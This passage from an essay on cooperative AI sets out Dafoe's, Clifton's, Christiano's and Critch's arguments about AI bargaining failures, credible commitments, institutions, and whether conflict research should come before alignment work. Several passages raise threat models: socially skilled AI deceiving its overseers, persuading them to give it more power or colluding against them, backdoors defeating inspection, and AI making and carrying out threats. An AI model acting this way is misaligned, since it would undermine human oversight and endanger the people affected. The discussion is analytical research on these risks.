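Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that AI systems might even be worse than people at cooperating with one another. People share biology and much of their culture, so they can often guess what others want, and two democracies can learn about each other from their newspapers. AI systems may have much less in common and much stranger goals. For example, most people wouldn't bet a whole company, double or nothing, on a coin toss. An AI that valued every extra dollar equally wouldn't mind the bet, so fear of losing everything might not restrain it in a dispute.

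Dafoe also doubts that AI systems will let their rivals examine their internal workings during a negotiation. Even if they did, a backdoor could defeat the inspection. Inspecting a copy is vulnerable too, because the rival must first make sure that the copy is genuine.

*Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) argues more generally that cooperation is an equilibrium, a stable pattern of behaviour among agents who depend on one another, rather than an ability that grows with intelligence. For instance, pricing programs that learn to collude do their jobs well but leave shoppers worse off. This is a good reason not to infer cooperation from intelligence alone. But more intelligent agents may be better at finding good equilibria, and the argument doesn't show how often they would fail to find them.

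### When perfect promises aren't enough

Clifton points out that incompatible commitments would remain a danger even if AI systems could make perfectly believable promises. Suppose two systems are dividing resources worth 100, and each must commit to demanding either 40 or 60 before learning the other's choice. If both demand 60, they fight, and each can expect 35, as in the earlier example of two evenly matched systems.

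A system that demands 40 gets 40 whatever its rival does. One that demands 60 gets 60 if its rival demands 40, and 35 otherwise. Demanding 60 is therefore the better bet if the chance that the rival demands 40 is above 20%. If both systems put that chance at 50%, both will demand 60 and go to war.

Clifton suggests that agents could prepare for this with conditional commitments. They might agree that if their demands clash, they will try a second way of settling the dispute, and if that fails, a third. Safe Pareto improvements are another such backup. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, DiGiovanni and colleagues in 2024 described conditions under which agents would each choose the same one. Each agent would then do at least as well as if it had fully given in to the others' demands.

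That result is encouraging for anyone who expects capable AI to avoid conflict on its own, but it depends on assumptions that CLR's researchers still want to relax or understand better.

### Why not leave the problem to later AI?

Clifton accepts that superintelligent agents will often find ways to cooperate, and that people with aligned AI assistants will be better placed to work on the problem than people are now. In the 2021 Center on Long-Term Risk overview, he still gives several reasons to start early.

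Alignment could fail early, in which case nobody would have aligned assistants to ask. If it succeeds, the early systems will face a bargaining problem when they design their successors, and they could lock in behaviour that makes later agreements impossible. Developers might also go straight to very capable AI without first building a series of weaker helpers, especially if they are competing hard.

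Once advanced systems are in use, events may move too fast for anyone to solve cooperation problems from scratch. Clifton also thinks learning about the limits of cooperation would help people plan, for example by showing how long a world with many powerful AI systems might last and how much it would lose through failed bargaining.

In later work, he adds that an AI system might be able to start a destructive war well before it can design a trustworthy successor or understand how a rival thinks. It might also know how to redesign itself to be more transparent but not dare to. If the redesign took six months and a rival spent them building weapons, the more cooperative system could lose everything.

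Some obstacles might remain even for very advanced AI. A civilisation's willingness to fight could depend on so many details that others could discover it only by running compute-intensive simulations of that civilisation's behaviour.

The danger of locking in bad bargaining behaviour is probably the most persuasive of these reasons for someone with an upside-focused view, since it could ruin the future even if alignment succeeds. The chance that alignment fails early matters more to someone with a suffering-focused view.

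Clifton wants early AI systems to start with ideas about bargaining that are sensible enough for them to improve on without first making a catastrophic commitment. He doesn't ask researchers to solve all of bargaining theory in advance. He suggests, among other things, a manual on which kinds of reasoning about commitments the people overseeing AI should encourage or discourage. Writing it would be a much smaller task than making AI cooperate perfectly, but the work is hard to postpone because people would need the manual before the first dangerous negotiations.

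The case for starting now depends on how long the dangerous period will last and whether today's research will apply to the systems that exist then. A longtermist who expects the period to last only a few weeks, or expects those systems to be nothing like today's, could reasonably work on something else.

### Christiano, Critch and better institutions

Christiano raised a different objection in the comments on Critch's *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (2020). He asked what technical research on many-agent problems would add if researchers already knew how to align one system with one person.

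He expected people to use the institutions they already have. Companies and governments could apply the same alignment methods to AI that serves an organisation instead of an individual. AI systems that represent different people could deal with one another in markets and democracies.

Christiano agreed that this would leave many important problems unsolved. He considered improving the relevant institutions one of the most important ways to make the world better, but he didn't think computer scientists were the best people to do it. He also wanted researchers to improve AI's ability to help guide society in a good direction, relative to its other abilities. He ranked this among the most important kinds of research other than alignment.

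Critch replied that giving everyone a more powerful assistant wouldn't automatically make society better able to survive, and could make things worse. He wanted AI to fit into society as well as serve its users, which requires systems that other people can see are fair and beneficial. For example, if a government had an AI that followed its orders perfectly, neighbouring countries might still prepare for war because they couldn't tell what those orders were. He thought that designing AI to fit into society was necessary to bring existential risk below about 3% or 1%.

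They also disagreed about how companies decide when to release AI. Suppose a company releases a product as soon as its reliability reaches 60 out of 100. Research that improves reliability brings the release forward, but the product still scores 60 when it comes out. Critch sees release decisions roughly this way, which is one reason he thinks some safety research does little to help humanity survive.

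Christiano found it more plausible that companies weigh reliability against other qualities, such as speed. Suppose the company instead releases a product once its scores for reliability and speed add up to 100. Without the research, it would have released one with 60 for reliability and 40 for speed. If the research raises reliability to 70, the company can release the product with a speed of 30. The public gets a safer but less capable product, so the research has done some good.

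Their exchange continued in 2021, after Critch published his story about the Production Web, in which automated companies gradually use up what people need to live. Christiano thought aligning individual systems well would basically prevent this disaster. The companies in the story choose less well-aligned AI because it is more capable, and in the end even their shareholders can't collect the profits. If alignment required giving up less capability, fewer companies would make that choice. Critch expected companies to settle for AI reliable enough to give its owners a competitive advantage, which might not be enough to keep humanity alive.

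Critch and Christiano agreed on more than their argument suggests. Critch said he didn't regard cooperation as the problem. He thought people were failing to cooperate on alignment, and that solving this would require skill at both cooperation and alignment. Christiano said he wasn't claiming that alignment was the most important thing to work on. Neither had much enthusiasm for multi-agent reinforcement learning. Critch had scored it 2 out of 10, and Christiano wouldn't have put it near the top of his list.

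They still disagreed about how much alignment research improves the outcome and how much technical research can improve institutions. Critch gave blockchains as an example of a technical idea that had changed how people cooperate, though he didn't expect them to save the world. He thought more such ideas were worth looking for.

Sammy Martin, who later gave the Cooperative AI Foundation's seminar with Clifton, made a similar point in the 2020 discussion. He suggested that experiments with learning agents might show that future AI is unusually likely to coordinate in some harmful way, and that a new regulation might then prevent it. Christiano agreed that it would be premature to assume AI needs only the improvements that would help any government.

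*A high-level model of AI bargaining* gives another reason to doubt that human institutions will be enough. It considers the possibility that advanced AI could make believable commitments that people can't, and use them in anything from lawsuits to diplomacy between national AGI projects. Diplomats, though long used to rivals who might break their word, have no experience with rivals who can irrevocably bind their successors in a fraction of a second.

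Christiano's objection therefore applies more strongly to general research on how simple agents learn to cooperate than to work on commitments and threats. He and Critch were debating multi-agent research in general, so their exchange doesn't show that he had considered and rejected surrogate goals or research on spite.

### AI that is good at science and bad with people

Some people who fear extinction would rather AI didn't become socially skilled at all. According to Dafoe, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute prefer systems that are strong in science but weak in social strategy. A plausible reason is that an AI that designs excellent medicines but hardly understands people would have trouble deceiving its overseers or talking them into giving it more power. Better social skills could also help AI systems cooperate against their overseers, which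 Dafoe considers one of the largest downsides of his programme.

Developers may struggle to separate the two kinds of skill. Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that he expects general systems to win out over narrow ones, because what a model learns in one subject often helps it in others. The best language model for poetry is often also the best for history and for writing emails. A company that wanted a purely scientific AI might have to accept weaker scientific ability, and its competitors might not.

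A system of this kind could also be dangerous in the way Clifton describes, because it might invent new weapons long before it could understand a rival or negotiate a settlement. This would matter a great deal if a government put the system in charge of its defences, but little if people handled all the diplomacy and used the system only to answer scientific questions.

Preventing AI conflict doesn't always require giving models better social skills. Keeping spite out of a model's training, for example, wouldn't make the model more persuasive. Clifton suggests looking for training environments that reward spite, such as contests that score each agent only relative to the others. Suppose an agent can give up 1 point to make its rival lose 3. It ends up with fewer points but gains 2 on its rival, so training would encourage it to do harm. Developers could change the scoring without teaching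 the agent anything about negotiation.

The objection is stronger against work that makes commitments easier to believe, and Clifton warns that partial progress in this work could make conflict worse. An agent has little reason to make threats that nobody believes. But if half of its targets believe them, making threats may be worthwhile, and the agent may then carry them out against some of the others. Perfect credibility might solve this problem, but the agents would have to pass through the dangerous stage of partial credibility first.

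### Is it better to prevent extinction first?

A longtermist could accept all of Clifton's replies and still put the next dollar towards preventing extinction or loss of control because she thinks, as 80,000 Hours does, that extinction is much more likely than anything worse.

Spending money on the less likely danger can still do more good. Suppose loss of control has a 10% chance and a catastrophic war between AI systems has a 1% chance, and the two would be equally bad. If another $1 million could remove either one ten-thousandth of the first risk or one five-hundredth of the second, spending it on preventing war would do twice as much good. The money might remove a larger share of the war risk because far fewer people have looked for ways to reduce it. But the share could also be smaller, if the problem has had so little attention because nobody knows how to make progress on it.

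How pessimism about alignment affects the case for preventing AI conflict also depends on a person's values. Suppose a project would prevent a catastrophic AI conflict in 1 in 100 possible futures, whether or not alignment succeeds. An upside-focused longtermist who thinks a failure of alignment would destroy everything of value cares only about the futures where it succeeds. If the chance of failure rises from 20% to 80%, the project loses three-quarters of its value to her, and she has more reason to work on alignment instead.

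Conflict research might keep its full value for someone with a suffering-focused view even if alignment fails, because she would still want to prevent misaligned AI systems from fighting and carrying out threats after humanity is gone. Two people who agree that alignment will probably fail could therefore disagree about whether that is a reason to leave conflict research.

### Disputes about facts and disputes about values

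Most of these objections are about facts. People with the same values can disagree about whether capable AI will cooperate, whether institutions can manage it, and whether social skills would make it more dangerous. The relative likelihood of extinction is also a factual question, but how much it matters depends on values.

To see how facts and values combine, suppose there are 10,000 equally likely futures and two projects that cost the same. An alignment project would turn 10 futures that end in extinction into good ones, and a conflict project would turn 2 futures with terrible AI conflicts into good ones. As in the earlier comparison of extinction with worse futures, extinction is worth 0 and a terrible conflict is worth −100, while a good future is worth 100 to an upside-focused person but only 1 to a suffering-focused person.

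| Person | Value of alignment project | Value of conflict project |
|---|---|---|
| Upside-focused | 10 × 100 = 1,000 | 2 × 200 = 400 |
| Suffering-focused | 10 × 1 = 10 | 2 × 101 = 202 |
| Suffering-focused, but expects later AI to prevent 49 out of 50 of these conflicts anyway | 10 × 1 = 10 | 0.04 × 101 ≈ 4 |

The upside-focused person agrees with the first suffering-focused person about every fact but still puts alignment first. The other suffering-focused person also puts alignment first, though she has the same values as someone who would choose the conflict project. Doubts about facts can change someone's plans without changing their values, as happened when Clifton stepped down as CLR's leader.

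Better evidence could also change the upside-focused person's ranking. If researchers found a way for the same money to prevent six terrible conflicts instead of two, she would value the conflict project at 1,200 and choose it over alignment. CLR wouldn't have to persuade her to give any extra weight to suffering.
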